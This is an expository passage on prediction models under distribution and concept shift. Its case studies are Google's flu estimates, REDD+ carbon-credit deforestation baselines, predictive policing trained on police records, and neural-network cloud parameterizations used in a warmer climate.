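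Kandula and Shaman also conclude that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first counts. Their figures don't support this, because the 0.301 is for the forecast, and the first counts had lower errors than the corrected estimates in four of the five seasons. The corrected estimates had the advantage of being available a week earlier. Adding that extra week of estimates reduced the mean squared error of forecasts one to four weeks ahead by a fifth, from 0.761 to 0.605.

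Google revised its model again in 2013 and 2014, and Kandula and Shaman found no marked improvement in the last version. The service closed in 2015, and Google offered researchers access to search data instead. Recalibrating any model built on those data requires a continuing supply of official figures and works only when the relationship between searches and illness changes slowly. If a news story doubles the number of searches overnight, a corrected estimate of 3% becomes 6% and stays wrong until new official figures arrive. Recalibration also does not make searches a cause of flu. Persuading healthy people to look up flu remedies would still raise the estimate without making anyone ill, and Google's suggested searches may have had this effect.

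Researchers have continued to study search-based surveillance, partly with new outcomes to predict. In 2021 the CDC's forecasting challenge switched from flu-related doctor visits to hospital admissions, which hospitals had to report from February 2022. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) uses cleaned-up search data to predict these admissions one week ahead. Admission figures still arrive a week late, so search data remain faster. The official series was too short to train on, so the researchers extended it back to 2012 with data from two older surveillance systems. *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series* (2026) examines prediction both from searches to COVID-19 and from COVID-19 to searches. The direction matters because searches that only follow published case numbers can't give early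 warning.

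## Deforestation forecasts behind carbon credits

Forest carbon credits depend on forecasts of how much forest people would have cleared if a conservation project had never started. Because the project did start, no official figures exist to check these forecasts, as they did within two weeks for Google's flu estimates. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere, and companies buy credits to offset their own emissions. If the forecast is too high, some credits are for protecting forest that nobody was going to clear.

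These projects are known as REDD+, short for Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and forest Degradation. Most of the evidence concerns projects certified by Verra, which runs the Verified Carbon Standard.

### From forecast to credits

The developer of a project first forecasts how many hectares of its forest people would clear without the project. This forecast is called the baseline. Every one to five years, an auditor checks how much forest the project lost. The project earns credits for the difference, minus any clearing it pushed elsewhere.

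Suppose the baseline is 1,000 hectares, people clear 400, and the project displaces another 100 hectares of clearing to nearby land. If each hectare holds the equivalent of 500 tonnes of carbon dioxide (a figure that depends on uncertain estimates of forest biomass), the project earns (1,000 − 400 − 100) × 500, or 250,000 credits. A baseline of 1,500 hectares would double the credits with no change in the amount of forest cleared.

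Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, describe the four older Verra methods for setting baselines. The developer chose a reference area, measured its past rate of forest loss, and projected the average or a fitted curve forward. Three of the methods required the reference area's exposure to the causes of deforestation to match the project's to within 10% or 20%, while the fourth set no such limit. One method also used a risk map to estimate how much of the expected clearing would fall inside the project. Risk maps typically use features such as distance to roads, settlements and the forest edge.

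### Roads, prices and enforcement

A road makes it cheaper to reach a forest and to sell what the cleared land produces, so distance to a road is partly a causal feature. It can also be a proxy, because loggers may build roads into forest they have already decided to cut. Distance to the forest edge is more of a proxy. Earlier clearing created much of the edge, so people tend to already have a reason to clear the forest near it.

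Even a causal feature has a stable effect only while other conditions hold. Suppose forest near roads loses 2% of its area a year and remote forest loses 0.2%. The government then starts fining people who clear land illegally, and both rates fall by three quarters. Forest near roads is still ten times as likely to disappear, so a risk map would rank places correctly. But a forecast based on the old rates would predict four times the actual loss everywhere. A fall in the price of beef could lower both rates in the same way. New land rules can also change the ranking, for instance by turning a stretch of roadside forest into a reserve.

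These are all cases of concept shift. A modeller could add enforcement and prices as inputs, but if enforcement hardly varied during the training years, they couldn't estimate its effect from the data. Even a model that captured this effect correctly would need a forecast of enforcement.

### The Brazilian Amazon after 2004

Brazil's federal government adopted an action plan against deforestation in the Amazon in 2004, and clearing fell sharply until 2012, even though the roads, soils and slopes that made a forest attractive to clear were mostly still there. Baselines commonly used average deforestation over the ten years before a project began, so the baselines for projects that started around 2009 included several years from before the plan.

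A simplified example illustrates the error. Suppose clearing was 100 units a year up to 2004 and then fell by 10 units every year, reaching 20 in 2012. A project starting in 2009 would forecast future clearing from the average for 1999 to 2008, which is 90. Actual clearing between 2009 and 2012 would average 35. A project that had no effect, where clearing just followed the regional trend, would appear to have prevented 61% of the expected deforestation.

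West, Börner and colleagues (2020), in *Overstated carbon emission reductions from voluntary REDD+ projects in the Brazilian Amazon*, checked the baselines of 12 projects against areas without a project. Ten were on private land, one was in an indigenous territory and one in a reserve where people may use the forest sustainably. For the projects on private land, the researchers chose comparison areas from Brazil's register of rural properties, preferring those in the same state and of similar size. For the remaining two, they used other indigenous territories and reserves.

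The researchers combined the comparison areas into a synthetic control, a weighted average chosen to resemble the project before it started. For example, if a project had been losing 2% of its forest a year, one property losing 1% and another losing 3% could represent it with equal weights. The weights also accounted for features such as slope, soil and distance to roads and towns. They then applied the same weights to the clearing that occurred on those properties after the project began. Because the properties faced the same federal enforcement and similar prices as the project, the synthetic control should include the effect of changes in both.

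Only four of the 12 projects consistently lost less forest than their synthetic controls. To see how large a difference could arise by chance, West and colleagues built synthetic controls for properties that had no project. Only one project, Maísa, had a reduction outside the range of these placebo results, and nearly 40% of the roughly 50,000 credits it had issued by 2017 may not have represented real emission reductions. The 12 projects together had forecast up to 24.8 million credits by that year and had issued 5.4 million.

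In 11 projects, the baseline was higher than the clearing in the synthetic control. The exception was Suruí, the project in the indigenous territory, which was also the only one that didn't base its forecast on past trends. Its developers had worked with local people to build a model of the community's land use. This is weak evidence for such models, because Suruí's synthetic control was one of two that had matched earlier clearing poorly.

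The comparison had other weaknesses. One synthetic control was only 61% as large as its project, and the comparison may have left out some relevant causes of deforestation. A historical baseline can also be too low. Clearing in the Brazilian Amazon rose sharply again in 2019, and a project that held its losses steady in such a year would get too little credit.

### Six more countries

*Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to Peru, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania, Zambia and Cambodia. These countries had no comparable property registers, so for each project the researchers scattered 1,000 circles of the same size as the project across the country. They kept circles whose surroundings had been losing forest at a similar rate and combined them into a synthetic control.

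The published version covers 26 sites. Inside Climate News' *Carbon Offsets to Reduce Deforestation Are Significantly Overestimating Their Impact* reports that only eight showed evidence of reduced deforestation. Projects with enough public data had forecast 89 million credits by 2020. The researchers considered 5.4 million of these, or 6.1%, real.

The preprint lists deforestation in hectares for 17 projects. One project's listed baseline is larger than its entire area, so the totals here exclude it. The other 16 baselines add up to about 320,000 hectares, nearly three times the 109,000 hectares lost in the synthetic controls. One of the 16, Biocorredor Martin Sagrado in Peru, had a baseline below its synthetic control, so the method did not make every baseline look inflated.

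The developers of Alto Mayo, a Peruvian project that began in 2009, forecast that 23,685 hectares would be deforested by 2020 without the project, and expected 5,151,165 credits on that basis. West and colleagues assumed that credits were proportional to hectares, which gives 217.5 credits per hectare. The synthetic control lost 8,783 hectares of forest and the project lost 5,454, so the project seems to have saved 3,329 hectares. At the same rate, that would justify about 724,000 credits, or 14% of the number the developers expected. By November 2021, however, Alto Mayo had issued 5.28 million credits, and buyers had already used 3.63 million of them to offset emissions.

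### The dispute over forest data and comparison areas

Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, called for the 2023 study to be retracted or heavily revised. Their objections deserve an answer on the merits, even though several of the critics, including Mitchard, worked for Space Intelligence, a forest-mapping company, and one sat on an advisory group for Verra's carbon standard.

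They found two errors in the calculation. The study had compared its estimates with the credits that projects forecast, rather than the smaller number they issued. It had also included clearing from before each project began in the baseline, which made the number of credits per hectare saved too low. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. For Alto Mayo, removing the 2,627 hectares lost by 2009 raises the estimate to about 814,000 credits, or 16% of the forecast. The other correction doesn't raise Alto Mayo's share, because the project issued slightly more credits than forecast.

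A more fundamental objection is that errors in the satellite map of forest loss shrink the measured savings. If the map detects a share d of real clearing and wrongly marks a share f of intact forest as cleared, the measured difference in clearing between two areas of equal size is the true difference multiplied by d − f. The map's makers report d = 0.83 and f = 0.002 for wet tropical forest, so a saving of 1,000 hectares would appear as 828. In drier parts of Africa, another study's figures were 0.19 and 0.08, which would reduce the same saving to 110. This could hide much of a successful project's effect in Tanzania or Zambia. The problem is smaller in Peru and Colombia, which had 17 of the preprint's 27 projects. Correcting for the wet-forest error rates raises Alto Mayo's share from 16% to 19%.

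The map also included more small clearings after 2012, when a new satellite and method made them easier to detect. Recorded deforestation could therefore rise in one area but not another, even if actual clearing stayed the same in both.

Mitchard and colleagues also argued that many of the circles were poor comparisons. The synthetic control for Mai Ndombe, a rainforest project in the Democratic Republic of Congo, combined four areas. Three were in savanna woodland and the fourth was more than 600 km away. The whole project lay in a logging concession and was meant to stop logging there, but none of the comparison areas was in a logging concession. The study they criticized had also left out distance to roads, which earlier research had found to be the most important predictor of deforestation risk.

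In *The REDD controversy*, the carbon-credit analysis firm Calyx Global defends using savanna in the synthetic control for a rainforest project. It argues that a synthetic control can predict a project's deforestation if the past rates and patterns match, whatever the reason. But the savanna is then a proxy for the rainforest, and past agreement is good evidence only if the same influences continue to affect both. A new logging policy, for example, might affect only one of them.

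West and colleagues had tested how well the synthetic controls predicted clearing in the last years before each project. A control passed if its error was below 0.5% of the project's area, which is lenient for a project that had lost less than 0.5% of its forest in total. Of 30 sites, 24 failed at least one of two stricter tests. Selecting the circles without the filter for similar surroundings also reversed the result for seven sites. One Colombian project went from saving 7,000 hectares to losing 2,500 more than its control. The estimates for individual projects, including Alto Mayo, are therefore much less certain than they look from the arithmetic.

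### Evidence from other methods

A later study by Swinfield, West and colleagues addresses part of the rebuttal. It combines six evaluations of 44 projects, including both of West's earlier studies, and finds that 36 reduced deforestation. Together, the 44 projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). A few very large projects account for most of the excess. Without the nine projects that issued the most credits, the ratio is about 4.

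Swinfield and colleagues tested the claim that public satellite maps detect less clearing than developers' maps. In 36 project areas, the public map they used showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% in the projects' own reports. This is evidence against the claim in general, but the 2023 study used a different public map, so the objection to that study isn't settled. They also couldn't compare the maps in reference areas, because project documents didn't report clearing rates there.

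Another objection is that outside researchers overlook local threats, such as insecure land rights, that also influence where people set up projects. In *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) calculated how strong an overlooked threat would have to be to explain the over-crediting. The 23 projects they studied claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers estimated, although five claimed less than the estimate. The strongest factor the researchers measured was accessibility, the travel time to the nearest urban centre. An overlooked factor as strong as accessibility would bring the estimates up to the claims in only five more projects. A factor twice as strong would bring the total to 15 of the 23, and one three times as strong would bring it to 17. The title is therefore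 a little too strong, since its claim depends on how likely such a factor is, though the researchers know of none.

These two studies share authors and data, so they aren't independent confirmations. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 52 projects in 12 countries, again with synthetic controls. According to iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, only 19% of the projects met their reported emissions targets.

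A project can be effective and still sell too many credits. *A global evaluation of the effectiveness of voluntary REDD+ projects* found that 40 projects cut deforestation by 47% in their first five years compared with similar forest elsewhere. But the absolute reduction was small, because little of that forest would have been cleared without the projects.

### Broken forecasts and inflated ones

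A developer who forecasts deforestation by averaging ten years of clearing, as the rules allow, will get too many credits if the government then cracks down. The forecast was honest, but the policy change made it too high. A developer can also get too many credits by trying several permitted reference areas and keeping the one with the most clearing. Updating baselines more often would help with the first problem, while the second requires taking the choice of reference area away from the developer.

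Brazil mostly fits the first description, although clearing had already been falling for four years when the earliest of the 12 projects began in 2008. Developers could therefore have seen that the ten-year average was out of date. The other six countries had no comparable national fall in deforestation after their projects started, so a change in policy is a weaker explanation there. West and colleagues suggest that developers may have relied on alarming trends, that baselines fixed for ten years went out of date, or that some developers deliberately inflated their baselines.

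Swinfield and colleagues looked for the source of the excess in 17 projects with mapped reference areas. These areas were easier to reach than the projects and had less forest, both signs of greater deforestation risk. The researchers started from the independent estimate of avoided deforestation, a median of 0.18% a year, and replaced its components one at a time with the projects' own. Using the projects' figures for their own losses raised the estimate to 0.20%, and using their reference areas raised it to 0.64%. Adjusting for the lower clearing rates on the developers' maps reduced it to 0.35%. The projects had claimed 0.95%, and the researchers attributed the remaining 0.60 points to the way developers projected future clearing. With only 17 projects, most of these steps were not statistically significant, and the 0.60 points include any differences the other steps missed.

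A developer may choose an unsuitable reference area without bad intent, simply because the land next door is familiar, and land outside a remote forest is usually easier to reach. The Martin Sagrado project's reference area was much more accessible than the project itself, yet its baseline was the one that fell below the synthetic control. Better evidence of selection is that other approved methods, or other settings of the same method, could have given more credible forecasts for most projects. Developers and certifiers both earned more from higher forecasts, but the data can't show why a developer chose a particular forecast.

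### Verra's new rules

Under VM0048, Verra's new methodology, developers no longer choose the reference area. Outside data providers measure average yearly clearing across a jurisdiction, such as a state, over the previous five or six years, and use a risk map to divide that amount among locations within it. If the jurisdiction loses 50,000 hectares of forest a year and the map assigns 0.4% of that to a project, the project's baseline is 200 hectares a year.

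Verra requires the risk map to pass a test against a simple benchmark, a map based on distance to the forest edge. It also requires at least two alternative maps, which may add roads and other factors. The benchmark sets the minimum accuracy and helps to choose among the alternatives. Much like the coordinates-only model of forest biomass in central Africa, it shows how much the extra inputs contribute. Clark Labs' *UDef-ARP*, software for the procedure, builds each model on an earlier part of the historical period and tests it on a later part. The software then refits the chosen model to the whole period and uses it to predict clearing in hectares per pixel per year.

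Testing on later years is a better check than holding out random pixels from the same years. But if enforcement was the same in both parts of the historical period, passing the test doesn't show that a map would stay accurate during a crackdown. The test also mainly checks where clearing is predicted to happen, while the predicted total is still based on past clearing. In the simplified Brazilian example, using a five-year average would lower the 2009 baseline only from 90 to 80, while actual clearing averaged 35.

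Swinfield and colleagues consider the outside providers and the end of developer-chosen reference areas substantial improvements, but warn that clearing in jurisdictions without a programme has differed from such forecasts by as much as 100%. Governments might also be keener to join when they expect clearing to fall, which would bias the errors towards issuing too many credits even if nobody manipulated the maps. In May 2026, Verra chose Space Intelligence and other firms to produce the new maps, according to Decarbonfuse's *Verra Selects Data Service Providers to Produce REDD Risk Maps* (2026).

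The researchers would prefer to issue credits only after measuring deforestation in comparison areas over the same years. A fall in beef prices or a new enforcement campaign would then lower the baseline as well as clearing in the project. But developers would not know in advance how many credits a given amount of protection would earn, which would make projects harder to finance. West and colleagues also point out that suitable comparison areas may run out during a long project, and that someone could deliberately degrade them to make the project look better.

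## Crime forecasts built on police records

Most crimes enter official records only if someone tells the police, whereas satellite maps show cleared forest whether or not anyone reports it. Place-based crime forecasting uses police records to estimate where the next crimes will happen, so that officers can patrol there and deter them. In a 2014 survey described in Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, 38% of participating police representatives said their departments already used predictive software. The best-known American product was PredPol, which changed its name to Geolitica in 2021.

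These forecasts predict records, and the share of crime that reaches the records differs between neighbourhoods, years and police forces.

### How one incident raises the forecast

The software divides a city into cells, for example squares 500 feet (about 150 m) across, and forecasts how many incidents each will have. PredPol's published model comes from earthquake research, where one shock raises the risk of aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the formula for one cell:

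λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where λ(t) is the expected number of incidents per day at time t, μ is the cell's background rate, and the sum runs over its earlier incidents, at times tᵢ. Each incident adds θω to the rate at once. The addition then fades at a speed set by ω, and over all later days it amounts to θ extra incidents.

Suppose μ is 0.02, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day. A burglary raises the cell's forecast from 0.02 to 0.05 incidents per day, and the extra 0.03 halves about every seven days. Other versions of the model spread some of the extra risk to nearby places. Each day, officers receive a map of the cells with the highest forecasts.

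A past burglary can be a causal feature, because burglars return to areas they know. It can also be a proxy for weak locks or dark alleys, which attract different burglars over time. Past and future records also both depend on how police record crime, which the formula does not account for.

### What a crime record measures

A crime enters police records only if someone reports it and the police record it. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) attributes around 80% of reports to victims or witnesses and about 6% to police on the scene. It cites Kensington, where the police usually accepted complaints from middle-class residents but tended to reject those from white working-class residents, and where racially mixed communities were less willing to complain.

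Reporting rates also vary by type of crime. Victims in the United States reported 63% of robberies to the police but only 38% of simple assaults, according to 2018 survey figures cited in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021).

Suppose two districts each have 100 burglaries. In the first, victims report 60% of them and the police record 90% of the reports, so 54 enter the database. In the second, victims report 40% and the police record half of those, so 20 are entered. A model that forecasts 54 and 20 for the next year would look accurate on held-out records, because the same recording practice produced the training and test data. Patrols assigned using its forecasts would go mostly to the first district.

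### Drug records in Oakland

To measure this kind of error, researchers need an estimate of crime that doesn't come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated the number of drug users in each grid square of Oakland, California. They combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, which is a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

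Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, following population density. Recorded drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where residents are mostly non-white and poor. These two areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. The estimates are spread evenly partly because the method applies national rates to local residents, but local differences in drug use are unlikely to explain a 200-fold gap.

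Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug records for every day of 2011 to find which squares it would have flagged for patrol. Police would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The patrols were simulated, and Oakland's police turned down the software, as Motherboard reported.

PredPol answered that it doesn't forecast drug crime or use arrest data. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), Lum replied that the Oakland data had also included reports that led to no arrest. She and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys provide an independent estimate, which most other crimes lack. Their argument applied to any records that cover some neighbourhoods better than others. PredPol's objection still limits what the Oakland figures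 show, since police discover drug possession largely by looking for it, whereas burglary victims usually call the police.

### Victim reports in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues tested whether using only victims' reports would solve the problem. They used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá's 19 urban districts in the first half of 2014. Across the districts, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of a crime, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported it.

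The district of Usaquén, for example, had more crime but fewer reports per resident than Kennedy. In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims and 13% of those reported it, which gives 2.3 reports per 100 residents. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of those reported it, which gives 3.6.

The researchers simulated six years of crime that matched these rates. They used the same type of model to generate the crimes as to forecast them, so that errors would come mainly from reporting. Each day the model picked the 50 cells with the highest forecasts, where each cell was 1 km across. Given every crime, it picked about the right number of cells in each district. With reported crimes only, it picked 20% of the correct number in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. To be picked, a cell in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as a cell in Kennedy.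 A simple moving average of past counts gave similar results.

Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate, to correct for unreported crime, brought the number of chosen cells closer to the truth, but the chosen cells were often the wrong ones. If two cells in a district each have 20 crimes and victims report 15% of them, one cell may by chance have one report and the other five. Dividing by 0.15 then gives estimates of 7 and 33 crimes. The correction restores the district's total but magnifies chance differences between its cells. Reporting rates also vary between neighbourhoods within real districts, which the simulation left out.

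The errors did not consistently favour rich or poor districts. Usaquén, one of the wealthiest parts of the city, had the lowest reporting rate. In the United States, too, some surveys have found that black, Latino and poorer victims are more likely to report a crime than white or richer ones, so the direction of the bias in a new city can't be assumed.

The displaced patrols in this study are simulated, but *Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos, 2018) describes the deployment of a similar model in Bogotá and reports partial field results.

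### Patrols that create their own data

Forecasts can also change the records they are later trained on. If officers patrol places with high forecasts and record the crimes they find there, the next forecasts for those places rise. Lum and Isaac simulated this by increasing the number of observed crimes by 20% in the places the algorithm selected for patrols. The gap between the algorithm's forecasts for targeted places and other places widened over the year.

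Ensign and colleagues analysed the loop with a mathematical model of one officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the officer visits one district, chosen at random with probability equal to its share of past records, and adds a record for that district if the visit finds a crime. Suppose each district starts with 10 records and a visit to either finds a crime 10% of the time. The districts are identical, but chance finds early on make later visits to the same district more likely. The long-run share of visits to A therefore differs by chance from one run of the model to the next, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

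Now suppose a visit finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would give B 11/21 of the visits, or 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues prove that when patrols follow recorded crime, B's share goes to 100%. Visits to B yield slightly more records on average, which lead to more visits and so to more records.

This takes a long time when the rates are so close. If chance played no part, B's share would pass 52.4% after about 330 visits but reach two thirds only after nearly 290,000. Early luck would therefore matter more in practice than the eventual takeover. A larger difference in crime speeds up the loop, and so does discarding old records, as PredPol did by training on a limited period. In simulations with two Oakland districts, the district with 57% of their combined estimated drug crime ended up with all the patrols.

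Reports from residents weaken the feedback loop because they don't depend on where the officer is. Suppose the crime rates are 10% in A and 30% in B, and reports and discoveries count equally. B should get 75% of the visits, but gets 82% under the paper's formula. The calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, which the Bogotá survey contradicts.

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction in which the software discards a share of the crimes discovered in each district equal to the share of the time the officer goes there. If the officer goes to one district 90% of the time and the other 10%, the software should discard 90% of the crimes discovered in the first and 10% of those discovered in the second. In their simulations, this brought PredPol's forecasts close to the correct ratio. The correction works only if a visit to either district is equally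 likely to uncover a crime that has occurred there.

The strength of the feedback loop in a real city depends on how much patrols add to the records. In a randomised trial in Pittsburgh that Akpinar and colleagues cite, officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in the temporary hot spots. If patrols deter crime, they would instead reduce the crimes recorded in a cell and lower its forecast, and the software might then withdraw the patrols that were working.

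### The Los Angeles trial

PredPol and the makers of HunchLab, a competing product, replied to critics that their software relied on crimes reported by the public. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) used data from a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions to test how such a system affected arrests. Akpinar and colleagues describe the researchers as affiliated with PredPol.

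On each day of the trial, officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol in their spare time. A random draw decided whether the map came from the algorithm or from a police analyst, and the officers didn't know which. The targets were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

The ethnic make-up of arrests hardly differed between the analysts' days and the algorithm's days. Among black, Latino and white people arrested across the three divisions, 41% were black on both, while 45% were Latino on the analysts' days and 46% on the algorithm's. Arrests inside the boxes were about twice as common on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm's boxes also had far more recorded crime.

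| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, analysts' boxes | Arrests per 100 recorded crimes, algorithm's boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

This is the best evidence here on what happened when officers used the forecasts, and it counts against the claim that the algorithm made arrests more biased. But the analysts presumably drew on the same crime reports as the algorithm. If those reports overstated crime in some neighbourhoods, officers would go there whichever map they used, and comparing the maps couldn't reveal the error. Each division also alternated between algorithm days and analyst days, so any records that patrols generated would have fed into later maps of both kinds. Dividing arrests by recorded crimes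 doesn't help, because those crime counts could be overstated in the same neighbourhoods. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't show whether arrests were biased to begin with, and that they had no data on stops and searches without an arrest.

### Plainfield's forecasts

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 Geolitica forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, from February to December 2018. Each forecast was for one type of crime in one box on the map during one police shift. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime, so the hit rate was below half a percent overall, and it was 0.1% for burglary.

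The hit rate makes the software look less accurate than it was, because few crimes were reported. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counts only 336 reported crimes of the forecast types in that period. If each had matched one forecast, the hit rate would still have been only 1.4%. The share of crimes that the software predicted, 34 out of 336, or 10%, is more informative. To judge that figure, a police chief would need to know how many crimes the same number of boxes would have captured if placed on the blocks with the most reported crime the previous year.

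Plainfield was a good place for the test because its officers hardly used the software. They visited only 129 of the forecast locations, and the department said those visits were coincidental. The Markup excluded those locations, so deterrence can't explain the misses. Unreported crimes can explain some of them, because a correct forecast of an unreported burglary would count as wrong. Even a perfect score would show only that the software could forecast Plainfield's crime records.

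Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which had bought HunchLab in 2018, hired Geolitica's engineers and was moving Geolitica's customers to its own patrol software, but said it had not bought the forecasting code. These reports don't indicate how many police forces forecast crime in this way in 2026. Research on the method has continued. For example, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) uses crime data from Baltimore. It applies a single reporting rate to every neighbourhood, which it acknowledges is a simplification, and predicts that the direction of the bias could even reverse over a longer run.

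### When the recording practice changes

A new law or an enforcement campaign can change the amount of crime, as happened with forest clearing in Brazil. Police records can also change while crime stays the same. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee, where residents, especially in black neighbourhoods, became far less likely to report crimes after news of police violence against an unarmed black man. In a forecast trained on the reports, this would have looked like a fall in crime. In Plainfield, the number of crime reports dropped sharply at the end of December 2018. The Markup could not establish why and left those weeks out of its analysis.

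*A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivia, makes crime reporting depend on trust in institutions. In this simulation, a policing reform that raises trust can increase the number of crimes police record without any increase in the number of victims.

Differences between police forces can be just as large. Plainfield counts only the most serious offence in each incident, so it records a burglary that ends in a killing as a murder. A force that records every offence would report more burglaries for the same events. If such a rule changes all of a city's counts by the same factor, a model trained elsewhere predicts the wrong number of crimes but still ranks the cells correctly.

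The ranking fails when the share of crimes recorded varies within a city. Suppose thefts are equally common near shops and in residential streets. Police in one city record 60% of thefts near shops and 30% of those in residential streets, while police in another city record 30% and 60%. A model trained on the first city's records would forecast twice as many thefts near shops as in residential streets. The second city's records would show half as many, so the forecast ratio would be four times too high. This is concept shift in the records, although thieves behave the same way in both cities.

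A transferred model can also look worse than it is. If the first force had recorded half of all thefts everywhere, its model would correctly forecast equal numbers of thefts in both kinds of street. The model would score badly against the second force's lopsided records, and retraining it on those records would improve its score but make its forecasts of actual thefts less accurate.

These transfer examples are calculations, and the disparities in Oakland and Bogotá come from simulations. None of these studies followed a trained model from one police force to another. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, tested the aftershock method in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. But the method estimates a separate background rate for each cell, so it must be fitted again in each new city, and the new fit reflects local recording practices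 as well as local crime. Brantingham and colleagues are optimistic that their findings on arrests would hold elsewhere with the same method and types of data, but pessimistic that they would hold if a force trained the model on arrests or on crimes that officers can choose whether to pursue.

Auditors can look for recording differences by comparing places that otherwise seem alike. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) groups regions by patterns in their crime records and checks whether each region's reporting profile is consistent with those of its peers. A mismatch can show an auditor where to look, but not how much crime is missing. Estimating that requires an independent source, such as a victim survey. The survey would have to ask where each crime happened, whereas surveys usually record where the victim lives.

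## Climate model components used in a warmer climate

A model is more likely to find a stable relationship in physical data than in police records, because water vapour condenses by the same rules in every year and country. Even so, neural networks trained on simulations of today's climate failed when climate modellers used them in a warmer one. Modellers have reduced the problem by expressing the networks' inputs in more suitable physical quantities. Selecting inputs with a causal discovery algorithm has helped much less.

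### Clouds smaller than the grid

A climate model divides the atmosphere into columns, usually 50 to 100 km across, and calculates how temperature, humidity and wind change in each one. A cloud may be only a few hundred metres wide, which is too small for the model to simulate directly. But clouds carry heat and moisture upwards, reflect sunlight and produce rain, so the model must include an estimate of their combined effect on each column. Modellers call this estimate a parameterization. Traditional parameterizations are simplified formulas, and their errors are a large source of uncertainty about future warming. Finer models can simulate storms directly but take too much computing time for long runs.

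Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018), in *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, trained a neural network to imitate the small, finer-scale storm simulations running inside each grid column of a model of an ocean-covered planet. For each column and half-hour step, the network received 94 numbers: the temperature, humidity and wind at 30 heights, the surface pressure, the incoming sunlight and two flows of heat from the surface. It learned to predict 65 other numbers, mainly how fast clouds and radiation heated and moistened the air at each height. It trained on about 140 million examples from one simulated year.

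The network then replaced the storm simulations and the radiation calculations in the climate model, which made that part of the model about 20 times as fast. In a five-year run, it closely reproduced the average climate and the frequency of extreme rain.

### Four degrees warmer

Rasp and colleagues then raised the sea temperature by 4 °C everywhere. The tropical rain belt blurred, and unrealistic heating patterns appeared near the surface. A network trained only on the warmer climate worked at the equator of the original climate but failed at the poles, which were colder than anything in its training data. A network trained on half a year from each climate worked in both and at the temperatures between them.

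In *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (2018), O'Gorman and Dwyer found a similar asymmetry with a random forest, which did poorly in a warmer climate than the one it was trained in but better in a cooler one. Data from a warm climate include cool air from outside the tropics that resembles tropical air in a cooler climate, but data from a cool climate have no examples of the hottest air in a warmer one.

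Training on several climates is the simplest remedy, but it requires simulations of the future climate that nobody can check against observations. Modellers would eventually like to train networks on observations alone, but observations cover only climates that have already occurred.

### Why humidity leaves the training range

In *Climate-invariant machine learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2024) looked for physical quantities whose distribution changes little with warming. They began with specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. Its upper limit rises almost exponentially with temperature. The warmest sea on the ocean planet is about 25 °C in their coldest climate and 33 °C in their warmest. Near the surface, air can hold about 20 grams of vapour per kilogram at 25 °C and 32 grams at 33 °C. Air at 33 °C that is 80% saturated contains about 26 grams, a value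 that hardly ever occurs in the coldest climate.

Suppose heavy rain begins when air is 80% saturated. At 25 °C, that threshold is 16 grams of water vapor per kilogram of air. A network that learned this number as a fixed threshold would predict heavy rain at 33 °C in air that is only half saturated. Temperature is also an input, so the network could in principle learn how the threshold changes, but training data from a cold climate contain no examples at 33 °C.

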